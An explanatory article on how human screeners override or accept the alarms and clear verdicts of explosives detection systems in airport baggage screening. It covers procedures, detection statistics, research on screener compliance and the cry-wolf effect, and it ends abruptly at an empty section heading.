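# Screener overrides of explosives detection alarms and clear verdicts in airport baggage screening

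## The machine's two verdicts and the screener's possible answers

Many of the X-ray machines that airports use to screen baggage have software that marks areas of a bag that might contain explosives. Such a machine is called an explosives detection system (EDS), or EDSCB in the version for cabin baggage. It gives an alarm if it marks anything and a clear verdict if it doesn't. A human screener usually looks at the image too, and under many procedures can override either verdict, by dismissing an alarm so that the bag continues without a search or by sending a bag to be searched although the machine marked nothing.

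Wrongly dismissing an alarm is much riskier than wrongly doubting a clear verdict, because it lets through an explosive that the machine had flagged, while doubting a clear verdict only delays a passenger by some minutes. Some authorities still let screeners dismiss alarms because most alarms are false, and searching every alarmed bag would mean opening a great many harmless ones.

### One bag, from scan to release

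At a checkpoint, the machine sends X-rays through a cabin bag and measures how much of the beam comes out the other side. From this, the software roughly estimates what kind of material each item is. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes the steps for the scanners that screen checked baggage in the United States. These scanners use computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the bag from X-rays taken at many angles. The software first separates the image into objects. It then calculates features of each object, such as its density, its mass and, on some machines, its atomic number, and compares them with the values of known explosives. An object that falls within the range for explosives and has enough mass raises an alarm.

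A committee of the US National Academies, which reported in 2013 on false alarms in checked-baggage screening, stated that CT cannot detect explosives and only estimates material properties, which software checks against criteria that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has set. A harmless object with the same density and atomic number as an explosive will therefore also raise an alarm. A red frame on the image means only that something in that area resembles an explosive in the properties the machine can measure.

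The screener's view depends on the machine. *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich, describes three generations. (The centre's chair, Adrian Schwaninger, also co-authored much of the published research on screeners and explosives software.) Conventional machines show the bag from one viewpoint. Multi-view machines show it from two, usually a main view and a side view, and put coloured frames around suspect areas. CT machines for cabin baggage show a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate, often with cross-sections, and they colour the suspect material itself.

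The rest of the image has artificial colours too. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) that orange usually stands for materials of low atomic number, which include most explosives but also food and fabrics. Metals appear blue, materials in between often appear green, and denser regions look darker. Most objects are partly transparent in the image and overlap, so the screener has to work out where one ends and the next begins. This often takes only around six seconds. The screener then either clears the bag or rejects it. Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners reject bags not only when they see a threat but also when they cannot be sure that there is none. Throughout the search, the screener is also looking for guns and knives, which explosives software does not cover.

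When the machine raises an alarm, regulation determines whether a screener can dismiss it from the image. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener studies the marked area and decides whether to let the bag pass or send it on. For American checked baggage, the screener follows a fixed series of checks called the on-screen alarm resolution protocol (OSARP), whose content is not public. Under an automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes on for search. Most countries use the automated decision for cabin baggage and some use on-screen resolution, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021).

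Rejected bags go to secondary search, where another screener tests them for traces of explosive, opens them by hand, or examines them by other means. If the search clears a bag, the passenger gets it back. Martz and Crawford report that in the American system for checked baggage, a bag that secondary search cannot clear goes to a bomb disposal team.

### Eight cases

Baggage screening has eight possible cases, because a bag either contains an explosive or does not, the machine either alarms or clears it, and the screener either accepts or overrides the machine's verdict.

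| Machine's verdict | Explosive in the bag? | Screener's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Yes | Accepts | The bag goes to secondary search, which can find the explosive |
| Alarm | Yes | Overrides | The explosive passes, although the machine had marked it |
| Alarm | No | Accepts | Staff search a harmless bag |
| Alarm | No | Overrides | The harmless bag passes and the airport saves a search |
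| Clear | Yes | Accepts | The explosive passes; machine and screener have both missed it |
| Clear | Yes | Overrides | The bag goes to secondary search; the screener has made good the machine's miss |
| Clear | No | Accepts | The harmless bag passes: the ordinary case |
| Clear | No | Overrides | Staff search a harmless bag that the machine had not marked |

Only explosives count as threats here, since the software marks nothing else. A clear verdict on a bag containing a gun is therefore not a machine error, and a screener who sends that bag to search has not corrected one. In a miscue, the machine alarms on a harmless part of a bag that holds a prohibited item elsewhere. A screener who inspects the framed area, finds nothing wrong there and lets the bag pass has judged the alarm correctly but missed the prohibited item.

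Automating the decision removes the two cases in which a screener dismisses an alarm. The airport no longer misses explosives that the machine has flagged, but it searches every harmless bag that the machine flags. The cases with a clear verdict do not change if someone still looks at those bags, as happens at most cabin checkpoints. In the checked-baggage system that Martz and Crawford describe, screeners see only bags with an alarm. Cleared bags go straight to the aircraft, so no screener can override a clear verdict. Manufacturers now offer the same arrangement for cabin bags. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a representative of Smiths Detection describes "alarm-only viewing", in which bags without an alarm pass with no human inspection.

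### Why the machine and the screener miss different things

An override can improve on the machine's verdict because screeners look for something other than what the machine measures. The machine responds to the material of the explosive charge. Screeners are trained to recognise the parts of a complete bomb, which specialists call an improvised explosive device (IED). These are a power source, a triggering device, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them.

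The difference shows most clearly with bare explosives, which are explosive material without the other components of a bomb. They count as a threat on their own because someone could carry them through a checkpoint and combine them with the other components afterwards. On the image, the material often looks like a harmless organic mass, so a screener who has learned to spot bomb parts has nothing to recognise. CASRA's 2019 newsletter reports that observations at airports suggest the same problem with three-dimensional images, though nobody had yet studied it.

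Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested this division of strengths in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Experienced screeners detected IEDs well without software, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year in the job, it substantially improved detection of both. The human advantage with complete bombs therefore comes with experience. CASRA warned in 2021 that EDSCB misses certain IEDs that only visual inspection can detect, and recommended that screeners keep looking for bombs however the airport handles alarms.

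### Measuring the machine, the screener and both together

The machine's hit rate is the share of threats on which it alarms, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags on which it alarms. The system rates are the same two measures for the machine and screener together, counting bags sent to secondary search instead of alarms.

Two more measures describe how often the screener accepts the machine's verdicts. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, define compliance as the share of alarmed bags on which the screener answers that a target is present, and reliance as the share of unalarmed bags on which the screener answers that none is. Both measures mix right and wrong verdicts. High compliance can mean that screeners accept true alarms or that they accept false ones, and separate figures for each are needed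 to tell which. The answer also concerns the whole bag, so a screener who answers that a target is present in an alarmed bag because of a knife elsewhere in it counts as complying.

The system hit rate follows from the machine's hit rate and the screener's answers:

System hit rate = machine hit rate × share of true alarms accepted + (1 − machine hit rate) × share of machine misses that the screener catches

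Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine alarms on 80% of explosives, and that screeners accept 70% of those alarms and catch 30% of the explosives the machine misses. The system's hit rate is 56% plus 6%, or 62%, which is lower than the machine's alone. The machine produces four true alarms for every miss, so a screener who dismisses one true alarm in ten must catch four misses in ten to match the machine's hit rate. If the machine's hit rate were higher, a screener who dismissed the same share of true alarms would have to catch a larger share of the misses.

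### Why the machines alarm so often

The software alarms when an object's density and atomic number fall within a set range. Widening that range makes the machine miss fewer explosives but alarm on more harmless items, such as shampoo and cheese. Imprecise measurement makes the choice of range harder, because the range must then be wider to catch the same materials. The National Academies committee stated that no algorithm can always find a threat and never mistake a harmless item for one.

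Designers mostly choose the wide range because a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm takes up the time of staff and passengers. Even so, the TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false-alarm rate in checked baggage cost the US government millions of dollars a year. People who meet many false alarms also tend to take alarms less seriously, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

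The usual figures for multi-view cabin baggage machines are a hit rate of 75–90% and a false-alarm rate of 6–20%. These figures date from 2018. In 2022, Huegli and colleagues cited Hättenschwiler and colleagues for them, along with a 2015 simulation study. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) still gives the same ranges. At these rates, a machine alarms on 6 to 20 of every 100 harmless bags and misses 10 to 25 of every 100 explosives.

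Newer machines are probably better, but the published evidence is thin. CASRA reported in 2021 that certain multi-view machines with updated software reached hit rates above 80% with false-alarm rates below 10%. For CT machines at the checkpoint, it gave a false-alarm rate "possibly below 5%", at least in the near future, based on information from airports and manufacturers. That figure is an expectation, not a measurement. Experience with checked baggage gives some reason for caution. According to the National Academies committee, the TSA recognised that CT scanners could have substantially higher false-alarm rates at airports than in certification tests. The committee found no hard data on the whole system beyond estimates of the overall rate.

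### How likely an alarm is to be true

A screener who faces a red frame does not need the hit rate so much as the chance that this particular alarm is true. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the machine and also on prevalence, the share of bags that contain a threat:

PPV = hit rate × prevalence ÷ (hit rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

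The numerator is the share of all bags that produce a true alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share that produce a false alarm. When threats are rare, 1 − prevalence is close to one, so false alarms far outnumber true ones even if the machine is good.

A machine's accuracy can be much higher than its PPV. In a 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 4.2% of the images contained explosives, and the simulated machine had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. It gave the correct verdict on 90% of images. However, these figures give a PPV of about 27%, so nearly three alarms in four were false. The PPV is even lower at a real checkpoint, where explosives are far rarer.

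Screeners see more threats than passengers actually bring, because airports add artificial ones. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other items into the images of real passengers' bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected item, the system immediately reports whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, the bag goes to further inspection. Regulations in many countries require TIP. It gives screeners practice at finding items they would otherwise almost never see, which matters because people are more likely to miss rare targets. It also records how many of the projected items each screener detects. In the European Union, a screener who falls below a set detection rate must take extra training.

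Covert tests are similar but use real objects, and they are much rarer. Instructed people try to carry prohibited items or simulated bombs through the checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport whose machines had no explosives software. TIP put items into 2.9% of bag images there, within the usual range of 1–4%. The 728 screeners were shown about 1.2 million projected items, or about 1,650 each, while covert tests in the same analysis averaged between two and three per screener tested. TIP results predicted covert test results, which suggests that the projected images exercise the skill needed to detect real objects.

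Images produced by threat image projection are not always realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one airport, and about a third of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Most of these faults occurred when items were projected onto loose objects in trays. Only 8% of the images with a bag, suitcase or rucksack had either fault.

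According to CASRA, prohibited items from TIP and covert tests appear in a few percent of images, and simulated explosives in 1–2%. A screener therefore sees one or two explosives per hundred bags, nearly all of them put there by the airport or the authorities.

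## Rules on dismissing an alarm without opening the bag

Airports follow one of four procedures when an alarm sounds. Two let the screener dismiss the alarm based on the image alone. The other two send every alarmed bag to secondary search, even if the screener is sure the alarm is false. In one of these, screeners are told to send the bag, and in the other they have no option to dismiss the alarm.

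### Four procedures

Free on-screen resolution leaves the decision to the screener's own judgement, while an on-screen alarm resolution protocol (OSARP) requires fixed checks first.

A search instruction requires a search whenever the machine alarms. The screener can see the image and has a control that releases the bag, but is not allowed to dismiss the alarm. Under an automated decision, the equipment diverts the bag, and the screener has no control to release it.

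| Procedure | Who sends the alarmed bag on its way | Can the screener dismiss the alarm from the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Free on-screen resolution | The screener, on his or her own judgement | Yes |
| Resolution under a protocol | The screener, after fixed checks | Yes, if the checks allow it |
| Search instruction | The screener, who must choose search | Physically yes, but the rules forbid it |
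| Automated decision | The machine and the conveyor | No |

Fewer explosives can reach secondary search when screeners are instructed to search alarmed bags than when the decision is automated. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine alarms on 80% of explosives. An automated decision sends all of those bags to search. If screeners follow a search instruction for only 95% of true alarms, 76% of explosives reach search because of an alarm. Screeners may fail to follow the instruction because the queue is long or because they remember many false alarms. An authority that relies on an instruction therefore has to check that its staff follow it, and one that automates the decision has to check that the equipment diverts the right bags.

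Descriptions of airport practice often don't make clear whether the equipment or a screener sends an alarmed bag to be searched. CASRA wrote in 2019 that some countries have alarmed cabin bags "automatically sent to secondary search", which could describe a conveyor that diverts the bag or a strict rule that a screener carries out by pressing a button.

The National Research Council's *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993) pointed out that fully automated detection equipment can reduce the human role but not eliminate it, because someone still has to use judgement to clear the alarms. With automation, that person makes the judgement at the search table, with the bag in front of them, rather than from an image.

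### American hold baggage, level by level

The American system for checked baggage has the fullest official public description. TSA's *Checked Baggage Capability Maturation Roadmap* (2023) divides the system into three levels.

At Level 1, an explosives detection system scans every bag that fits through its opening, and the bags it clears go to the aircraft. Some airports instead use explosive trace detection at this level, which tests for explosive residue. TSA then had about 1,689 explosives detection systems and 2,638 trace detectors for checked baggage.

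At Level 2, a screener looks at the image from the Level 1 scan and applies the OSARP. The screener can clear an alarm if they can resolve it by eye. This is the only point in the American process where someone can dismiss a machine's alarm without touching the bag.

Level 3 is a physical search in which staff open the bag and use trace detection. If they cannot clear the bag, they refer it to TSA's explosives specialists or to local police, who make the final decision.

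Bags too large for the machine skip Level 2 and go straight to Level 3. According to the National Academies committee, bags that the machine had scanned but could not assess also went straight to Level 3. The committee's examples of these "exceptions" were bags with solid objects that the X-rays could not penetrate, bags that the conveyor system had lost track of, and bags lying so badly in the machine that it scanned only part of them. Screeners could not clear an exception from its image. The American system thus combined two of the four procedures, using a protocol for alarms about a bag's contents and automatic diversion for bags without a usable scan. This division is sensible because a screener with only part of an image has little basis for clearing the bag.

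TSA's roadmap also describes a possible trial in which the system would automatically send the bags of "selectee" passengers, whom the authorities have picked for extra screening, directly to the area where staff open bags. A screener could not clear such a bag by viewing its image.

A 2022 TSA fact sheet describes how the levels work together at Long Beach Airport in California. The airport has two machines that can each process 600 bags an hour, and it handles about 2,800 checked bags on an average day. If a machine alarms, the system sends the image to a screener in a separate location. The screener follows "an established protocol" and either releases the bag or sends it to one of six search tables. Staff search bags in view of a camera and leave a notice inside any bag they open.

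According to the same fact sheet, about 5% of checked bags nationwide need a physical inspection. TSA was then screening 1.4 million checked bags a day, which works out to about 70,000 searches daily. The number of alarms that screeners dismiss can't be calculated from this, because the fact sheet does not give the share of bags that set off an alarm.

The contents of the protocol are not public. TSA's public documents establish that it exists, who applies it and what can happen to the bag afterwards. They do not list the checks, name any alarms that always require a search, or explain what a screener should do when in doubt. An outsider cannot tell how much discretion the protocol gives screeners. It could be almost a search instruction, if it requires a search for most kinds of alarm, or close to free resolution, if its checks are loose.

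### Time and staffing

TSA's design standards for baggage systems, which airports use to decide how much equipment and space they need, take dismissed alarms into account. In January 2025, TSA listed *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards Version 8.0 for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems*, issued in March 2023, as the current edition. TSA invited comments on it until the end of October 2023 in preparation for a Version 9.0.

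The 2015 edition of TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* contains assumptions about the false-alarm rate and the "clear rate", the share of alarms that screeners resolve on screen. It also limits how long an on-screen decision may take and explains how to calculate the number of viewing stations, search tables and trace detectors an airport needs. Version 8.0 has since replaced it, so the 2015 values are no longer a guide to current practice.

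A calculation with invented rates shows how the clear rate affects the number of search tables an airport needs. If two machines like those at Long Beach together screen 1,200 bags an hour, their full capacity, and alarm on 15% of them, screeners have 180 alarms an hour to review. At 30 seconds an image, that is an hour and a half of work for every hour of operation, so the airport needs two viewing stations. If screeners clear two thirds of the alarms and each search takes five minutes, the remaining 60 bags need five hours of searching for every hour of operation, or five tables. If screeners could not clear any alarm from the image, all 180 bags would need a search, and the airport would need fifteen tables.

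An airport that designed its search room assuming screeners would dismiss most alarms cannot switch to searching every alarmed bag just by changing a rule. It would also need more space and staff, or machines with fewer false alarms. Even without a rule change, bags would pile up at the search tables at busy times if screeners cleared fewer alarms than the designers had expected.

### Plans to resolve alarms from a distance

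Level 2 screeners work from an electronic image, so they need not be at the same airport as the bag. TSA's roadmap mentions a "regionalized" OSARP within the United States as one thing that an "open architecture" would make possible. TSA uses "open architecture" to mean common data formats and interfaces, which would let equipment and software from different manufacturers work together.

However, the roadmap gives no locations, staff numbers or opening dates for regional centres. Its more detailed plans for remote screening concern bags that arrive from abroad and continue on a domestic flight. TSA planned to develop requirements for this in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, test it in 2024 and 2025, introduce it in 2026 and 2027 and expand it from 2028. According to a note under the schedule, the office in charge had no programmed funds for checked baggage, and all these efforts depended on money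 becoming available. The schedule is therefore evidence of what TSA wanted in 2023, but only weak evidence of what it does now.

Passenger Terminal Today reports that US Customs and Border Protection has begun a trial in which its officers can look at X-ray images of checked bags from a foreign airport before the aircraft lands. The trial does not change TSA's screening requirements, so it does not let customs officers dismiss explosives alarms on TSA's behalf. The agency was testing the process with American Airlines on a daily flight from Sydney to Los Angeles. Passengers in the trial can continue to their connecting flight without checking their bags in again, unless customs officers want to inspect the bags.

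Two other plans in the roadmap relate more directly to the quality of on-screen decisions. One is a common workstation, with the same controls and image format for every make of scanner. This would let TSA move screeners between sites more easily, and it would be useful in a regional centre that received images from several makes of scanner.

The other is threat image projection, which shows screeners artificial threats during their normal work. Real bombs are so rare that, without it or frequent covert tests, an authority can hardly tell how often its screeners dismiss true alarms. TSA had let screeners dismiss alarms on checked baggage for years, but in 2023 it was still planning to introduce threat image projection for those bags, with research first and deployment in fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

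### What the National Research Council found about false alarms

The most detailed public study of false alarms in this system is the National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013). It is now out of date, because it describes the system as it was when the council's committee met, between October 2008 and June 2009.

The committee distinguished the exceptions from false alarms in the narrower sense, in which the machine assesses a bag and flags something harmless as a possible explosive. The machine can alarm on a single item that resembles an explosive, or its software can merge several neighbouring items into one object that meets the alarm criteria, even though none of them would alone. Better software could separate items more reliably, and better measurements could distinguish explosives from more kinds of harmless material, but neither would help with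 a bag that the conveyor system has lost.

The committee noticed that people in the field used "false alarm rate" and "probability of false alarm" interchangeably. It used the first for the number of false alarms among all bags scanned, and the second for the chance that a particular bag, given its contents, would set off the machine. The rate included exceptions, while the probability covered only bags the machine could assess. An airport with a troublesome conveyor could therefore have a high false alarm rate even if its scanners were good.

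Most of the cost of false alarms was staff time. Airports also needed equipment to separate alarmed bags, secure rooms to open them in, and a way of tracking each bag to the search room and back to its flight. The committee added that staff could not look for other threats while they were resolving false alarms. It also said that a lower false-alarm rate would make it easier to add materials to the limited list of explosives that TSA had tuned the machines to detect.

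The committee could not say which causes of false alarms mattered most. The machines could record false alarms and their causes in many ways, but nobody collected or analysed the records comprehensively. Even the share of bags that counted as exceptions was not readily available. The records also did not show which alarms came from faulty hardware or a badly reconstructed image and which came from the recognition software.

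One of the committee's proposals would let machines, in effect, dismiss their own alarms. The airport would scan each bag several times and search it only if enough of the scans raised an alarm. If a single scan detects a threat with probability δ, and the airport searches bags with at least *q* alarms in *N* scans, then the probability that a bag with a threat goes to search is:

P(search) = sum, for *k* from *q* to *N*, of C(*N*, *k*) × δ^*k* × (1 − δ)^(*N* − *k*)

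Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* scans out of *N*. For a harmless bag, the same formula applies with α, the probability of a false alarm in one scan, in place of δ. The committee assumed δ = 0.9 and α = 0.2 as illustrative values, not measurements of real machines.

| Rule | Bags with a threat that go to search | Harmless bags that go to search |
|---|---|---|
| One scan, one alarm | 90% | 20% |
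| At least two alarms in three scans | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| At least three alarms in five scans | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| At least four alarms in five scans | 91.9% | 0.7% |

On these figures, repeated scanning both finds more threats and causes fewer searches. But the formula holds only if the scans are independent, meaning that a false alarm on the first scan does not make one on the second more likely. The committee argued that bags would shift on the bumpy conveyor and that different machines could take their cross-sections at slightly different depths. That may well help when the software has merged two items that happened to touch. It helps much less when an item's material resembles an explosive, because the material stays the same however the bag lies. If half of the 20% of harmless bags that alarm contained such an item and alarmed on every scan, the false-alarm rate could not fall below 10%,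 however many scans the airport added. The benefit therefore depends on how many false alarms come from each cause, and the committee had no data on that.

The committee also suggested X-ray diffraction, which measures how the atoms in a material are arranged, and mass spectrometry, which identifies chemicals and could replace or supplement the trace detectors used in secondary search. Both would give staff information about the suspect material that they can't get by studying the image from the first scan for longer.

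According to its roadmap, TSA has since added lower false-alarm rates to the requirements that manufacturers must meet. The roadmap also describes a process for weighing detection against false alarms, so that TSA can introduce better detection without exceeding the existing false-alarm rate at airports. This process treats the false-alarm rate as a limit on how much more the machines may detect, much as the committee had described it.

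Little else had changed by 2023. The machines still distinguished materials by density and effective atomic number. The committee had described X-ray diffraction as commercially available, but TSA scheduled research on it to begin in 2022 or 2023 and a demonstration for 2026 or 2027. The roadmap also includes data mining to find out which ordinary belongings cause false alarms. The committee had been unable to rank the causes because it lacked this information.

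### Does a protocol improve decisions?

A protocol might improve on free resolution by making screeners check things they would otherwise skip. Members of the National Academies committee watched TSA staff use such a protocol at San Francisco airport in February 2009. Yet Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), who tested a protocol in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, wrote that nobody had previously investigated whether such protocols worked.

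Their experiment simulated hold baggage screening. Professional screeners looked at X-ray images and decided whether each bag contained an IED. The researchers compared three conditions: two-dimensional images from several viewpoints, rotatable three-dimensional images, and rotatable three-dimensional images with a specific OSARP. Without the protocol, screeners did equally well with two- and three-dimensional images. They did better with the protocol.

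"Better" here refers to d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of image apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve, and both rates refer to the screeners' answers. A screener who guesses has a d′ of zero. The measure is useful because calling more bags suspicious does not raise it by itself, since that increases both hits and false alarms. According to the published abstract, d′ was higher with the protocol, but the abstract doesn't give the values or the number of screeners, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

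*Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Isenschmid, Hättenschwiler and colleagues, 2019), a second account of the same experiment, reports that screeners who used the protocol took longer and had a "more neutral response bias", meaning that they leaned less towards one of the two answers. It matters greatly for security which answer they had leaned towards before, but the abstract does not mention it.

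A higher d′ does not by itself show that fewer bombs get through. Suppose, again with invented figures, that screeners without a protocol find 70% of the bombs and wrongly reject 10% of harmless bags, and that with the protocol they find 85% and wrongly reject 15%. Their d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.1, their bias becomes neutral, and they miss half as many bombs. If they had instead started at 90% and 30%, which also gives a d′ of about 1.8, reaching the same 85% and 15% would raise d′ just as much, but they would miss more bombs than before. The protocol would mainly have saved searches.

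The protocol may have helped because it slowed the screeners down, whatever its checks were, since people often make better decisions when they look for longer. It would help to compare the protocol group with a group that had no protocol but had to spend the same time on each image. This matters in practice because TSA's standards limit the time for an on-screen decision. If most of the benefit came from the extra seconds, an airport could lose it at busy times.

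The experiment therefore gives limited support to the claim that a protocol improves decisions. It was reported in a conference paper that was not peer reviewed, and it tested only one protocol, which may not resemble TSA's. Screeners also had to look for complete bombs, which they are already fairly good at finding, while software helps them most with bare explosives. The experiment did not test whether a protocol would stop a screener from dismissing a true alarm on a block of bare explosive.

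The 2018 study's finding that two- and three-dimensional images were equally good no longer looks like a general rule. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026) summarises 2025 research by Latscha, Merks, Sauer and Schwaninger, who compared the two kinds of image at the same quality. Screeners detected more with three-dimensional images, especially in difficult, crowded bags. The inspection could take longer, but CASRA considers the newer systems more efficient overall because they raise fewer false alarms. The 2018 finding about the protocol is less affected, since it also held in a comparison of three-dimensional images with and without the protocol.

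### Cabin baggage

For cabin baggage, practice differs between countries and is harder to find out. CASRA's 2019 newsletter divides countries into those that allow screeners to resolve alarms on screen and those that send every alarmed bag to search. It does not name the countries in either group, so it does not show which approach each European Union member state takes under the common aviation security rules in Implementing Regulation 2015/1998.

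In the United States, TSA's public description of alarm resolution at the checkpoint focuses on what happens after the bag is scanned. The description appears in *Alarm Resolution Capability Management* (Chan, 2019), a set of slides by the official then in charge of this area at TSA. Screeners first have to identify the item that caused the alarm, find it in the bag and take a sample. They can use trace detectors, bottled-liquid scanners, and test kits that change colour in contact with certain chemicals. If they still cannot resolve the alarm, they pass it to an explosives specialist, who also has a device for chemical analysis. The bag and its owner then either continue to the gates or are kept out.

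Chan's slides do not state whether a screener may dismiss an alarm from a checkpoint CT scanner by looking at the image. One of TSA's aims was to resolve alarms during primary screening, including on CT machines, before the bag reaches the search table. TSA could do this with software that raises fewer false alarms or by letting screeners dismiss them on screen, but the slides do not specify which it intended.

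Another aim was to automate more of the process so that screeners make fewer decisions when they resolve an alarm. This would not require searching every alarmed bag, because a second algorithm could clear the alarm, as in the National Academies committee's proposal for repeated scans. A bag cleared this way would pass without a search or a human decision.

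## How often alarms are dismissed, and the cry-wolf effect

No airport or authority appears to publish how often its screeners dismiss explosives alarms. The public figures on American checked baggage are too incomplete to calculate the rate.

Even if a dismissal rate were published, it would be a poor measure of security, because almost every alarm on a real passenger's bag is false. A screener who dismisses nine alarms in ten could be doing the job very well. An airport needs threat image projection or covert tests to find out whether that screener would also dismiss a true alarm. Researchers use simulated machines instead. Most published experiments that test professional screeners on explosives alarms come from one Swiss group with ties to a supplier of training software.

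### Three simulated machines

The most direct evidence comes from *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), in which 122 airport screeners looked for guns, knives, IEDs and bare explosives in simulated cabin baggage screening. Each image showed a bag from two viewpoints, and simulated software drew red frames around areas that might contain explosives. Huegli describes the design and results in more detail in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021).

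The same group's earlier paper, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, had found that screeners with single-view machines ignored many true alarms on bare explosives. The experiment grew out of discussions with national aviation security authorities, who wanted to know whether this also happened with the more common multi-view machines. The researchers also wanted to see whether a machine with fewer false alarms would help, so they compared three machines.

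The standard machine resembled the multi-view machines then in use at checkpoints, with a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The low-alarm machine found only 60% of explosives but alarmed on only 5% of harmless bags. According to earlier computer simulations, that was few enough for an airport to search them all without slowing the checkpoint. The researchers thought a hit rate of 60% might still deter attackers, who have often preferred methods with a low risk of being caught.

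The part-time machine represented a standard machine that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk. Its hit rate (21%) and false-alarm rate (5%) were therefore both about a quarter of the standard machine's, so its alarms were just as likely to be true.

| Machine | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | .3 | 28% |
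| Low-alarm | 60% | 5% | .5 | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | .3 | 32% |

The compliance column covers true and false alarms together. CASRA's account does not give the share of images with explosives, but the other figures in the table are consistent with one another if it was about 9%.

Screeners detected complete bombs (IEDs) well with every machine. The system hit rate was between 79% and 88%, even with the part-time machine, which marked only about one in five IEDs. Bare explosives were much harder to detect. With the standard machine, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on them. The machine marked 86 of every 100 bare explosives, and screeners let through roughly 43 of those. With both the standard and the low-alarm machine, screener and machine together found fewer bare explosives than the machine alone.

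### What "cry wolf" means

Following Shlomo Breznitz, Huegli and colleagues defined the cry-wolf effect in their 2022 article as a lack of compliance that results from exposure to many false alarms. The name comes from the fable of a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when the wolf comes. Researchers who apply the fable to warning systems usually cite Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, from the early 1980s.

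People rarely stop responding to unreliable alarms altogether. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects matched their response rate to the expected probability that an alarm was true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they would respond to about a quarter of them. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none.

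Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, noted that some people partly blame the cry-wolf effect for certain aircraft collisions, and that false alarms are known to cause such behaviour in health care and systems monitoring.

Research on baggage screening uses the term "cry-wolf effect" in two ways. Sometimes it means the cause in Breznitz's definition, the experience of many false alarms. At other times it means an outcome, a system hit rate below the machine's own. The outcome can occur without the cause. For example, a screener who had never seen a false alarm might still dismiss a true one on a bare explosive because the marked area looked like food. Screeners dismissed half of the true alarms on bare explosives, but that alone does not show that false alarms were to blame.

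### Distrust, matching or not seeing the threat

There are at least three explanations for why screeners dismiss true alarms:

- **Learned distrust:** each false alarm lowers the screener's opinion of the machine. More false alarms should then mean lower compliance, and screeners who say they distrust the machine should accept fewer alarms.
- **Probability matching:** the screener accepts alarms at the rate at which they are true. Compliance should then follow PPV, however many false alarms there are.
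- **Not seeing the threat:** the screener examines the marked area and finds nothing suspicious. Screeners should then accept more alarms on recognisable threats than on unrecognisable ones, even with the same machine.

In the 2020 results, compliance was 28%, 48% and 32%, while the PPVs were 30%, 50% and 30%, which at first glance looks like strong evidence for matching. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task with automated explosives detection* (2019), a conference abstract by the same three authors on what is apparently the same experiment, suggested that screeners use a matching strategy, particularly for difficult targets.

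But a close match between compliance and PPV proves very little. Compliance combines two separate habits:

Compliance = PPV × share of true alarms accepted + (1 − PPV) × share of false alarms accepted

A perfect screener accepts every true alarm and no false ones, so compliance (the share of alarms accepted) equals PPV (the share of alarms that are true). Compliance also equals PPV if 30% of alarms are true and a screener accepts 30% of all alarms at random, without looking at the image. But that screener lets through 70% of the explosives that the machine has marked, while the perfect screener lets through none.

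Screeners in the experiment dismissed too many true alarms on bare explosives for their judgment to have been perfect. But they accepted true alarms more often than false ones, which CASRA says rules out random dismissal, so they must have used the image to some extent.

Compliance would rise with PPV even if screeners ignored PPV, because a larger share of the alarms would be true. For example, if they accepted 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones on either machine, their compliance would be 28% when 30% of the alarms are true and 40% when half are. With these invented shares, the mix of alarms would account for 12 of the 20 percentage points between the standard and the low-alarm machine, and a change in behaviour would account for the other 8.

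A better test of whether screeners' behaviour changed is to compare how often they accepted true alarms on the same kind of threat with different machines. Huegli writes that screeners ignored many true alarms, especially with the standard machine, which suggests that its lower PPV did make them more dismissive. However, his account gives a figure for dismissed true alarms only for bare explosives with the standard machine.

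### Does the number of false alarms matter, or the share?

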